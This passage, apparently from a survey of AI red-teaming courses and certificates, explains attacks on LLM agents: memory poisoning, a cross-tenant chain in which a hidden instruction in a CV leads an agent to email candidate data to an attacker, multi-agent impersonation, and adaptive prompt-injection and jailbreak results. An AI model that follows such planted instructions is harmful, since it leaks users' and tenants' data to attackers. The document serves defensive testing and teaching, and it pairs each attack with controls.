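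Poison can also spread when an agent acts on a false memory, because the record of that session goes into memory and may create another copy. In A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that recalled the refined poison recalled a later copy. Deleting the original note would not have kept the poison out of the 13% that recalled only copies. To delete every copy, the owner needs a record of which memories came from which earlier ones.

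The attack is weaker when the memory already holds genuine history. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and mixed the types of task, the poison affected no later tasks in Letta and 5% in Memora, though 45% of the Memora runs had at least one affected task. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) had already found that relevant, correct memories made poisoning much harder on older models. A class that starts with an empty memory therefore makes the attack look easier than it would be against an assistant that has been in use for a long time.

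*MemPoison* (2026) found that, across ten undefended agents, poisoned memories pushed 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Poisoned memories from tool results or other agents did more damage than those from users.

Researchers use the same names for different measurements, which makes studies hard to compare. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts an attack as successful once the false memory is stored, and uses "retrieval success rate" to measure the memory's influence on the agent's later behaviour. Yang and colleagues use the same term to measure only whether the agent recalls the memory. A report should state what counted as a success and which attempts it included.

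### Controls that pass alone and fail together

The most advanced part of the class covers platforms that serve several client companies, or tenants. Meesala, who has reviewed thirteen agent platforms, teaches that an attack can get through even when every isolation control passes its own test.

In an invented example, two recruiting firms, Alder and Birch, use the same platform. Each has its own candidate database, but their agents share a memory of general tips, such as how to read an unusual CV layout. An assessor tests three controls.

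| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can read only their own firm's candidates | Alder's agent requests a Birch record | Refused |
| Only the platform's agents can write shared tips | An outsider submits a tip | Refused |
| An agent that has read an outside document cannot send data out | An agent reads a hostile CV and tries to send an email | Refused |

An attacker now sends a CV to Alder. Alder's agent reads it and saves a tip to the shared memory. The tip contains a hidden instruction, but the memory accepts it because a platform agent wrote it. That night, Birch's digest agent recalls the tip, looks up Birch's own candidates and emails their details to the attacker. The digest agent is allowed to send email because it has not opened an outside document.

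All three controls worked as they had in the tests, and the database never gave one firm's records to the other. Even the design in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), which takes the tenant's identity only from the login, would have let Birch's agent read those records. The platform failed because it lost the information that the tip came from a stranger's CV. *CONTINUITY* (2026) calls this "security-context discontinuity".

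The memory control was flawed because it checked who wrote the tip and ignored where the text came from. A stricter test of the memory alone could have found the flaw, but an assessor has little reason to write that test without knowing that the email rule depends on the text's origin. *CONTINUITY* proposes stating what every control assumes and what it guarantees. Here the email rule assumes that the platform can always recognise outside text, and the shared memory doesn't guarantee that.

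The platform should fix this by labelling each memory with the sources its author had read. Birch's agent would then lose permission to send email when it recalled the tip. Giving each firm a separate memory would block the attack through Alder, but the attacker could still send a CV straight to Birch. Restricting email to a fixed list of recipients would stop this message even if every earlier control failed. The class appears to use "boundary-independent" for this kind of control, which doesn't assume that another boundary has held.

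*CoSA* (2026) provides some experimental support for the general claim. It tested agents with add-on skills. Agents with a combination of skills broke security rules in 41 of 60 requests, compared with 5 of 60 when they had only one of the skills. They completed 55 of the 60 tasks in both conditions, so a test of whether the skills worked would not have revealed the difference. The researchers selected the combinations, so the 41-in-60 rate is not an estimate for skills that users happen to install together.

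In the recruiting lab, participants rerun the chain with one control switched on at a time, to see which break it and which change nothing. This can mislead them when controls depend on each other. In the Alder and Birch example, labelling memories and the email rule together stop the leak, but neither has any effect on this attack alone. Four controls give 16 combinations. A script could run a harmless version of the attack twenty times on each, 320 runs in all, and record whether the agent stored the planted note, recalled it and acted on it.

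## OffSec and Hack The Box: exams that require a full attack

In 2026, OffSec and Hack The Box, two companies that train penetration testers, launched exams in which candidates have to find an attack chain themselves on a simulated company network and then write a report. OffSec awards the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI) certificate, and Hack The Box awards the Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE). The AIGoat class, by contrast, gives participants an attack chain to practise and a certificate for attending.

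### AI-300 and the OSAI exam

AI-300, the course for OSAI, opened on 31 March 2026 and has eleven modules. The syllabus begins with how AI changes the ways attackers can get into a company, and with reconnaissance, which here means finding a target's models, databases and exposed services without alerting its defenders. Five modules cover agents, systems of several agents, document search, embeddings (including the inversion attack that AI Red Team Academy teaches) and MCP tools. The next three cover the AI supply chain, the servers that run models, and threat modelling. In the capstone, learners attack a whole simulated company.

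OffSec expects learners to have a solid grounding in security and some familiarity with language models. According to OffSec's *OSCP to OSAI* (2026), they don't need machine-learning experience or the company's OSCP, a well-known certificate in ordinary penetration testing. Prices start at $1,749, and OffSec estimates that the material takes 50 to 100 hours.

The exam lasts 24 hours, with an OffSec employee watching remotely, and candidates then have another 24 hours to submit the report. The network has two attack chains of three machines each. Both chains start from a public entry point and end at the same domain controller, the server that manages logins across a Windows network. A separate machine with an AI flaw becomes reachable from either chain. In the exam guide, OffSec gives the points for each type of machine but not the number of each type in the chains. Only one split adds up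 to 100:

| Target | Machines | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flaw, in a chain | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Ordinary flaw, in a chain | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| AI flaw, separate machine | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Domain controller | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| No intended flaw | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An experienced network tester can't pass by avoiding the AI parts. The pass mark is 75. A candidate who breaks into both ordinary machines, the domain controller and three AI machines has only 70, so everyone who passes must score on at least four of the five AI machines. Finishing one chain isn't enough either. Even if all three of its machines had AI flaws, the chain, the domain controller and the separate machine would give only 65 points.

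The two secure machines add realism, but candidates get no credit for correctly identifying them as secure. In paid work, assessors often have to make and defend that judgement.

OffSec can reduce a score to zero for poor documentation. The report must include every command, script and relevant output, so that a competent reader could repeat the attack by copying and pasting.

### How one agent gives work to another

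AI-300's fourth module covers three attacks on multi-agent systems: impersonating an agent, manipulating messages and corrupting a workflow. All three exploit the trust between agents. OffSec compares mapping this trust to mapping permissions on a Windows network, where a tester looks for an account that can be used to reach a more powerful one.

Suppose the furniture shop now has a front-desk agent that reads customers' emails and a refund agent that pays money back. The courier has its own agent that answers questions about parcels. When the front-desk agent delegates a job, its model writes a request in ordinary language and the runtime sends it to the other agent, which runs its own loop with its own tools. The reply is added as text to the front-desk model's input, much like a tool result.

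At each handover, one model's output becomes another model's input, and the text usually gets shorter. The refund agent may receive a two-line summary instead of the customer's email.

The courier's agent belongs to another company, so the two sides need a common way to communicate. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, works roughly like this:

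1. The courier publishes an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, skills, web address and accepted forms of login.
2. The shop's software reads the card, obtains a credential by a separate route, such as OAuth, and sends its request over an encrypted connection.
3. The courier's server checks the credential and opens a task. Its agent may ask for more information while it works.
4. The server returns the result to the shop's agent.

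A2A relies on ordinary web security for identity. The server's certificate shows that the shop has reached the courier's web address, and the credential shows the courier which client is calling. The courier can also sign its card so that the shop can detect a forgery, though the protocol doesn't require a signature.

As with MCP, none of this proves that the shop's staff wanted a request or that a reply is true. A2A also leaves the courier to decide what each caller may do, so a courier that checks only the login might let any client redirect any parcel.

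### Impersonation, altered messages and corrupted workflows

Impersonation is easiest when agents share a message channel and identify themselves only in the text. If the refund agent trusts any message that claims to come from the front desk, anyone who can write to the channel can pose as the front desk. Between companies, an attacker could publish a card with the courier's name and skills but a different address, then wait for a shop's software to choose it from a directory. The refund agent's software should identify senders by their credentials, and the shop should keep its own list of approved agents and addresses.

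Attackers can also tamper with messages in transit. Encryption protects a message between two machines, but not while it waits in a queue or passes through a third agent. An attacker who controls the queue or that agent could change the account number in a refund request, or resend an old request to collect the money twice. To prevent both, the sending software can sign each message together with its recipient, its task number and a number that the recipient accepts only once. Signing doesn't protect against a hijacked sender, because its false messages also carry valid signatures.

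A workflow can be corrupted without a false identity or an altered message. Suppose a customer falsely writes that the courier has confirmed a sofa lost. The front-desk agent reports the loss as fact, without saying that the claim came from the customer. The other agents then act on genuine messages from trusted colleagues: the refund agent pays, a stock agent writes off the sofa, and a purchasing agent orders another.

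The shop might add agents to review refunds, but they help only if they have evidence of their own. If each reviewer misses 20% of false claims, three independent reviewers would all miss the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three read the same misleading summary, their errors are no longer independent, and together they could miss nearly as many false claims as one reviewer. A firmer control is for the refund tool's code to check the courier's records and refuse to pay unless they show the parcel was lost.

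*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how such an attack spreads. The researchers put hostile text in web pages and files that one agent would read. That agent reported the text to an orchestrator, which then had another agent run the attacker's code. With GPT-4o as the model, attacks through web pages succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The result still matters for testing because agents that pass when tested separately can fail when they work together, like the controls in the Alder and Birch example.

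An assessor can trace the sofa fraud as in the CV test, by putting a harmless marker in the false claim, in this case a reference number. The message logs then show where the claim was first repeated without its source and which agents acted on it. If the refund tool has the check, the logs should still contain the misleading summary but no payment.

### The AI Red Teamer path and the COAE

Hack The Box's training covers more of machine learning and less about agents. The company built its AI Red Teamer path with Google and aligned the twelve modules with Google's Secure AI Framework, a guide to protecting AI systems. The modules listed in Hack The Box's *Full AI Red Teamer Job Role Path now available* start with the basics of AI, then cover prompt injection, attacks through a model's output, and data poisoning, and end with privacy and defence. Three modules cover evasion, in which an attacker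 alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it.

According to the time estimates in a learner's review, *Hack The Box Academy*, data poisoning and evasion take about nine of the path's 19 days, while MCP is a large part of one module of about eight hours. That module covers attacks on vulnerable MCP servers and the risks of malicious ones. Someone who mainly assesses agents will find more on them in AI-300, while the path suits a tester who also has to examine spam filters or image classifiers.

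Suppose the furniture shop uses an image model to decide whether a customer's photo shows real damage. One of the simplest evasion attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes the photo like this:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the photo as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error. The attack changes every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction, so the model gives the photo a different label though a person may notice no difference. Calculating the gradient requires access to the model, but an attacker can sometimes prepare the photo on a similar model and use it against the real one. Other attacks in the path change only a few pixels.

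In *Retex*, Belt describes preparing for and passing the COAE but doesn't disclose what the exam contains. Belt already worked in penetration testing, found the mathematics harder than the tools, and needed outside explanations for some modules. The reviewer also struggled with the mathematics and took about two months to finish the path alongside other commitments. Both accounts come from people who finished, so they show little about how many give up.

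Exam candidates spend seven days assessing a simulated company's AI systems and must submit a professional report, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. The report template in SysReptor's *HTB COAE Report* (2026) has space for each flaw's root cause, impact and severity, a walkthrough of the attack, and short-, medium- and long-term fixes. OffSec's exam guide calls for a detailed account of the vulnerabilities and the attack but doesn't mention fixes.

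Some entries in the COAE column below come from Diablo's *Academy Certifications*, which sets out the general exam rules for Hack The Box's certificates.

| | OSAI | COAE |
|---|---|---|
| Required beforehand | No other certificate | The whole training path |
| Time | 24 hours, plus 24 for the report | 7 days, including the report |
| Supervision | Live, by an OffSec employee | None |
| To pass | 75 of 100 points, with documentation | A minimum score and a professional report |
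| Price | From $1,749 with the course | $550 a year with the path |
| After a first failure | Wait 4 weeks and use or buy another attempt | Start a second attempt within 14 days of feedback |
| Renewal | OSAI never expires, but OSAI+ lasts three years | No renewal requirement in the general rules |

It's worth checking the COAE price before paying. When the exam launched, Hack The Box included it in the Silver Annual subscription, which has cost $550 since 12 October 2026. But according to *Pricing changes on HTB Academy*, the Silver plan comes with a voucher for one "specialist" certificate, and an "expert" one requires the $1,400 Gold plan. The COAE may now require Gold, since it has "expert" in its name.

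People who pass OffSec's exam receive both OSAI and OSAI+. In a handbook written before OSAI+ existed, OffSec (2025) says holders of its other expiring certificates can renew them by retaking the exam, passing a more advanced one, or earning 120 continuing education credits over three years. All three options also require a $145 annual membership. Webinars earn one credit an hour, up to 40 a year. If the same rules apply to OSAI+, a holder could renew it by watching 120 hours of webinars over three years, without attacking a newer agent.

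### CMCPSE: a narrower exam

The Certified MCP Security Expert (CMCPSE) covers only MCP. Practical DevSecOps (2026), a training company, launched it in June for $599, with 60 days of lab access, more than 30 exercises and a six-hour practical exam. Its topics include poisoned tool descriptions, login and permissions, isolated environments for tools, the safety of third-party packages, and building a secure server.

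The CMCPSE would suit an engineer who runs MCP servers and has to repair them. Because its scope is narrow, a pass is easier to interpret than a pass on a broad exam, where a candidate may have earned few points on MCP. But a CMCPSE holder may know little about retrieval poisoning or agents that delegate to one another.

Practical DevSecOps wrongly claims that no major training platform teaches security professionals to break and defend MCP servers. AI-300 had included a module on attacking MCP since March, and Hack The Box's path teaches both attacks and mitigations. Practical DevSecOps also calls the certificate the first of its kind, which may be true if that means the first practical certificate devoted to MCP alone.

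### What a pass proves

An exam is valid for a purpose if its results support the conclusion someone wants to draw from them. An OSAI pass could be good evidence that a person can break into an AI system but weak evidence that they can judge whether a control works. An exam is reliable if the same candidate would get a similar result on another day, with different machines or from a different marker.

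Test designers often write an observed score X as T + E, where T is the candidate's average over many equivalent exams and E is the error on one occasion. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

A value of 1 would mean that luck had no effect. For a certificate, the more useful figure is often the share of candidates who would get the same pass-or-fail result on two versions of the exam.

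Neither OffSec's exam guide nor Hack The Box's exam pages give a pass rate or cite a validation study. A pass rate alone would prove little, since a low one could reflect a demanding exam, unprepared candidates or a faulty lab. A study would provide better evidence by having people who passed, people who failed and experienced testers without the certificate all assess the same new agents. Markers who didn't know which group each person belonged to could count the real flaws that person found, the false ones they reported and the repairs that worked.

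OffSec doesn't explain why it chose 75 points. EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* gives more detail about its own exam. EC-Council tries out each version on a sample group, rates the difficulty of each question and sets a separate pass mark for each version, between 60% and 85%. This doesn't show that the exam predicts good work, but it does address the problem of one version being harder than another. OffSec faces that problem in its OSEP exam, which draws sets of machines at random from a pool (OffSec, *OSEP Exam FAQ*).

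Repeated attempts make a pass harder to interpret. A candidate with a 30% chance of passing each time has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even without learning anything in between. According to OffSec's *What is the Exam Retake Policy*, candidates must wait four weeks after a first failure, eight after a second and twelve after each later one. Hack The Box's general rules for companies, which Diablo describes in *Enterprise Certifications*, allow unlimited attempts per voucher, with feedback from an instructor after a failed first attempt. The feedback may make candidates better testers, but it can also teach them how to pass that particular exam.

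#### Candidates who use AI

In March 2026, OffSec told prospective candidates that the OSAI exam would bar chatbots. In the current exam guide, OffSec encourages candidates to use AI at every stage and calls effective use of AI a core part of the assessment. OffSec has argued against allowing chatbots in its exams in general, on the grounds that a chatbot is like help from another person and that candidates would rely on it instead of their own method.

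The new rule is realistic because testers use AI at work, but it means the exam scores the candidate and the AI together. A capable agent might find some of the flaws with little direction, and a candidate who can pay for a stronger model may have an advantage. OffSec could measure the AI's contribution by running several agents through the exam without a person and publishing their scores. A candidate's pass at 75 would be much less impressive if an agent alone scored 60 than if it scored 10.

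TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* describes a compromise in which the training company's candidates may use AI but must disclose how they used it and show their own understanding in their work. An employer that bars staff from sending client data to outside models should ask OSAI holders what they can do without those models.

#### Targets that change

OffSec acknowledges that an AI system can respond differently to the same input, which makes an exam less reliable unless its designers allow for it. Suppose the right attack on a 15-point machine works on only 5% of attempts. A candidate who tries it twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so about a third of equally skilled candidates who stop there would miss the points. If the attack worked half the time, almost none of them would miss the points.

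Exam designers can run a known solution a hundred times before using a machine and adjust the machine if the solution often fails. They can also accept any attack that reaches the goal. Paul Campbell, who leads a security team at Cisco, acknowledged in OffSec's *Paul Campbell's Experience in the OSAI Early Access Program* that lab answers are hard to standardise when several approaches work.

Variation also complicates the report, because a marker who copies and pastes a genuine attack may see it fail. Candidates can protect themselves by saving the complete output and stating how many times they tried. OffSec's guide doesn't require that count, and SysReptor's COAE template has no field for it, but a client needs it to work out the attack success rate.

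If an exam uses a hosted model that its provider updates, an attack that worked in July may fail in December, and two candidates with the same certificate will have faced different tests. Keeping the old model makes their results comparable, but the exam then measures skill against a model that companies may no longer use. Protocols also change. The first OSAI exam date was 15 July 2026, and the current MCP specification came out 13 days later.

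The date someone passed therefore matters when a certificate never expires. A good exam could give more weight to longer-lasting skills, such as tracing untrusted text to a dangerous action, than to finding wording that fools one model.

### How employers use the certificates

Campbell gives the most specific account of an employer using this training. Almost every product that reached the Cisco team included some AI, and the testers ranged from beginners to people with 15 years of experience. Campbell wanted them to share a method so that the company wouldn't need a separate AI team. The clearest benefit Campbell reported was "a lot more confidence".

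OffSec published the account as a case study, and it doesn't measure what the team could find before and after the course. The team's confidence might come from better skills or from having a checklist. The team was still planning to pursue the certificate, so its experience is evidence about the course, not the exam.

Less evidence supports the providers' broader claims. OffSec (2026) called OSAI "the definitive antidote to superficial understanding" in a press release on 16 June, a month before the first exam date. In *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026), Hack The Box tells employers that the certificate can standardise skills across their staff and that AI expertise is becoming a requirement for senior attack-testing jobs, but it cites no hiring data. Surveys in OffSec's marketing report a shortage of AI skills among security staff, but they don't show that a particular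 exam identifies people with those skills.

Employers in the United States can describe a security job with the NICE Framework, a public vocabulary of work roles, tasks, knowledge and skills from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework doesn't award or rank certificates. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, links courses to NICE roles in its training catalogue, and its *Hack The Box* page has listed five of the company's older certificates. A listing helps people find training but doesn't show that graduates do the job well.

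An employer can use the framework to list a job's tasks and compare them with what an exam requires candidates to do. If the job includes approving agents for release, OSAI would cover finding and exploiting flaws but not recognizing when a system is sound. The employer could test that by giving applicants two small agents, one with a planted flaw and one with a working control, and asking them to judge each agent and report how many attempts they based the judgment on.

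## SANS SEC536: matching each attack to a control

SEC536, by Foster Nethercott and Mick Douglas, is a three-day course in attacking AI systems from SANS, the training organisation whose summit included the FinBot workshop. Unlike OffSec's exam, which gives credit only for the attack, the course follows each attack with the design decision, control or warning sign that would have stopped or revealed it.

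SANS's *SEC536* lists 15 full labs in three sections.

| Section | Where the attacker works | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's input | AI assistants; reconnaissance; prompt injection; poisoned memory and context; computer vision |
| 2 | The servers and programming interfaces (APIs) behind the model | Jailbreaks and weight theft; architecture flaws; timing side channels; hidden API fields; model extraction |
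| 3 | Alignment, the chat page, agents and MCP | Alignment failures; a sycophantic (over-agreeable) AI; code stored in a chat page; agents; MCP servers |

Students first learn how text gets into a model, then attack the systems around it, and finish with agents, where one injection gives the attacker access to every tool the agent has. The course's second section also covers how to bypass a model's safety training and the filters around it.

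The course is new. In May 2026 SANS listed a two-day trial version with ten labs, and it has since added five on poisoned memory, timing, model extraction, sycophancy and stored code. None of the 15 lab titles mentions a fix, whereas AIGoat participants build a defence and then rerun the attack. SEC536 students could try this at home, because they keep the virtual machine that contains the exercises.

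The matching exam is the GIAC AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT), from SANS's certification affiliate. GIAC uses a format called CyberLive, in which candidates work on virtual machines while a proctor watches online or at a test centre. They have 120 days to sit the exam once GIAC activates their attempt. Until 9 February 2027, people can buy the exam only with the course.

GIAC's page for the GAIPT exam doesn't list the number of questions, time limit or pass mark. Another GIAC exam designed around a three-day format, the Offensive AI Analyst, has 56 questions, lasts two hours and requires 67% to pass, which may be a rough guide. GAIPT's seven published objectives require candidates to "understand" or "be familiar with" their subjects, and none mentions repairing a flaw or writing a report. They also don't specify whether candidates must complete a whole attack chain, as they must in OffSec's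 exam.

### Flaws in the software around the model

Stored cross-site scripting (XSS) is an old web flaw in which a site saves an attacker's code and later sends it to another visitor, whose browser runs it. A chat page gives the code a new way in. At the furniture shop, it could happen like this:

1. A customer writes a delivery note that contains web code.
2. The shop's agent fetches the note and quotes it in a reply.
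3. The chat software saves the reply in its transcript.
4. A manager opens the transcript. The page inserts the reply as HTML, the language of web pages, and the manager's browser runs the code.

The code now acts with the manager's login, so it can read or change whatever the manager can. The flaw is in the page, which treats the model's output as safe. The agent only had to quote the note accurately for the attack to work, so a better-behaved model would not fix the flaw.

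The simplest repair is to display replies as plain text. If the shop wants bold type and links, the page should first convert the reply to HTML and then remove everything except a short list of permitted elements. Cleaning before the conversion can miss code that the conversion creates. Replies also arrive in fragments, and a filter that checks each fragment separately can miss code split between two of them. The page should therefore clean the whole reply so far each time it updates. As a second barrier, the shop can tell browsers to run scripts only from approved files.

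An assessor can test the fix with a note containing code that, if it ran, would only change the page's title. The title should stay the same, and ordinary bold formatting should still work.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets the shop's server to fetch something for them. If the agent has a tool that opens web pages, a user or an injected instruction can give it the address of a machine inside the company's network that the server can reach but outsiders can't. On some cloud systems, one such address returns temporary passwords.

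The tool should look up the IP address behind each URL, refuse internal addresses, connect only to the address it checked, and repeat the check after every redirect. Checking only the text of the URL doesn't help much, because a harmless-looking name can lead to an internal machine and a public page can redirect to one. If the agent needs only the courier's website, the shop's firewall can block everything else.

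Model APIs often have authorisation gaps like the one in FinBot's file server, so any logged-in customer can use restricted functions or open other people's conversations. In a related flaw, mass assignment, the API copies every field in a request into the customer's record. A customer who guesses the name of a hidden field can then raise their own spending limit or become an administrator. The code should list the fields that customers may change and ignore the rest. SANS also teaches students to look for model servers and monitoring dashboards left open to the internet, some of which hold complete histories of users' prompts.

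The last of these flaws costs the owner money. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone sends requests that use as much paid computing as possible, for example by trapping an agent in a loop. The bill can rise quickly because the runtime sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If the first input has b tokens and each step adds a more, then n steps use this many input tokens:

total = n·b + a·n(n − 1)/2

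With b = 5,000 and a = 2,000, ten steps use 140,000 tokens and a hundred steps use 10.4 million, about 74 times as many. Providers often charge less for repeated input, so the bill may rise less steeply. A limit on requests per minute would not catch this, since the customer sent only one request. The runtime should cap the steps in each request and each customer's daily spending, and check both caps before every model call.

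### Is alignment a control?

All of these repairs work even when the model does what the attacker wants. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends, which includes refusing harmful requests and ignoring instructions found in documents. The course's central claim is that "Alignment is not a control; it is a probability adjustment", so SANS teaches that this training can't provide the same protection as the repairs.

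The description is technically accurate. A model gives every possible next token i a score z, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Training raises some scores and lowers others. Since exp(z) is above zero for any score z, training can make a bad output very unlikely but can't rule it out.

That alone is a weak argument against relying on alignment, because someone could also guess an encryption key by luck. But cryptographers can estimate how long it would take to guess a key, and nobody can estimate how long it would take to find a sentence that fools a model. And because the attacker chooses the input, a model's average result on a fixed list of attacks matters less than the worst result a determined search can find.

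Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran such searches against twelve published defences, adapting the attack to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a standard test to 96% with the adapted attack. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers together succeeded in every scenario.

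The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to the defence's confidence scores. Their results show that the defences can fail, but are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary criminal would get through.

Some developers of trained defences now limit their claims accordingly. *RAISED* (2026) claims resistance only to fixed attacks. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but the search never got enough feedback to improve its attempts, so they did not count its failure as evidence of robustness. Assessors should be equally careful, since an attack may fail because the search was poor rather than because the defence is strong.

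### Newer models resist better, and attackers improve too

In late 2025, a single strong attack got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. By July 2026, on a different Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

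Progress against prompt injection differs between companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its rivals' models. Attacks succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the most resistant of them. They succeeded in 20.0% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly an improvement on 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If the shop received 100 hostile messages, each with an independent 0.2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 18%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly have produced it.

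A model can also score well on a fixed test and badly against an attacker who keeps trying. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in an experiment based on a standard attack set. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts in 20.8% of cases.

A weak model may look safe only because it cannot carry out the attacker's task. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The results of Peters-Gill and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76% for Pro. An assessor should always report a model's attack success rate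 together with its completion rate on ordinary tasks.

Google DeepMind ran the most demanding of these tests. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents attacked each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts, and had up to 320 tries. To succeed, they had to make the target call a particular tool unrelated to its task, with almost exactly the right inputs. For example, they had to make a target that was booking a tutoring session record someone's blood pressure.

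| Target model | Scenarios that resisted 150 attempts | Scenarios that resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (downloadable) | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacking model in these runs. When weaker Gemini models attacked it, it resisted all 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. A good test result can therefore go out of date when attackers get a better model, even if the target hasn't changed.

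Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections outside the model, and they chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a harmful act. The figures therefore don't measure the rate of theft from Google's products. The researchers still concluded that companies should not rely on hardening the model alone.

SANS is right if a control has to stop a determined attacker. But the attack success rate in that test fell by more than half between two Claude models, from 5.5% to 2.0%, so it makes sense for the shop to choose a resistant model. It should still put a limit in code on any action where a single mistake would be unacceptable.

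*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against leaking secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds of attack. With a filter outside the model checking its output, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits secrets the owner can describe in advance, but it can't determine whether a payment is legitimate.

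### Designs that limit a hijacked agent

A more ambitious approach is to design the agent so that outside text can't choose its actions. Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern uses two models: one plans and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers helped design, turns this into a working system. For the shop's late order, it would run as follows:

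1. The planning model sees only the employee's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that looks up the order, fetches the tracking record, has the record summarised and emails the summary to the address on the order.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. The second model reads the tracking record and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and whether the shop's policy allows that use.

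A hostile tracking note can make the summary false, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the planner set the number of emails and the recipient before the note was fetched. If the planner wrote two alternatives into the program, the note may affect which one runs, but it can't add a third.

The drawback is that the planner can't see what the tools return. It has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, and it can't handle a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the actions themselves come from a document. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such open requests are also the most dangerous. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the action came from the document and 43.3% when the user specified everything.

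They compared four designs that restrict what an agent may do, and measured how many ordinary tasks it still completed when nobody was attacking.

| Design | What it restricts | Loss in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool calls, by a policy based on the request | Up to 7 percentage points |
| ROPE | Sensitive inputs, which must trace back to the user | Up to 7 points |
| DRIFT | Tool calls, by a plan and a model that looks for conflicts | 18 points on GPT-4o-mini, 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
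| CaMeL | The whole program, before it reads outside data | The largest loss on four of five models |

ROPE's low cost needs confirmation from other researchers, because Ma and several of the same colleagues designed it. Because DRIFT relies on a model, it was also vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models get better at planning. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues on 112 professional tasks, it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

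They also found that the protection can fail when agents delegate to each other. In their example, one agent reads job applicants' records, which contain a planted instruction. A coordinating agent has the records summarised and puts the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it includes an email to the attacker in its plan. Each agent follows CaMeL's rules, but the system loses track of where the text came from, as in the Alder and Birch example.

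Their repair sends instructions and data separately, and software refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the repair. The repair lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The tests used fixed attacks, so their results are a weaker reason to trust the repair than its design, which keeps the hostile text from reaching the planner.

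A company that can't rebuild its agent can run it inside a restricted environment. Pirch and colleagues call such environments wrappers and studied one, NVIDIA's NemoClaw. A wrapper can limit which files and networks an agent reaches, but it doesn't keep untrusted text out of the model's input.

CaMeL suits the shop's late-order request because the employee names the action, but it doesn't suit "Deal with this morning's emails", which leaves the action open. For that job, a model without tools could read the emails and propose actions from a fixed list, such as "refund order 512". An employee could then approve each action before ordinary code carries it out.

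## SpecterOps LLM Tradecraft: teaching automated testing and measurement

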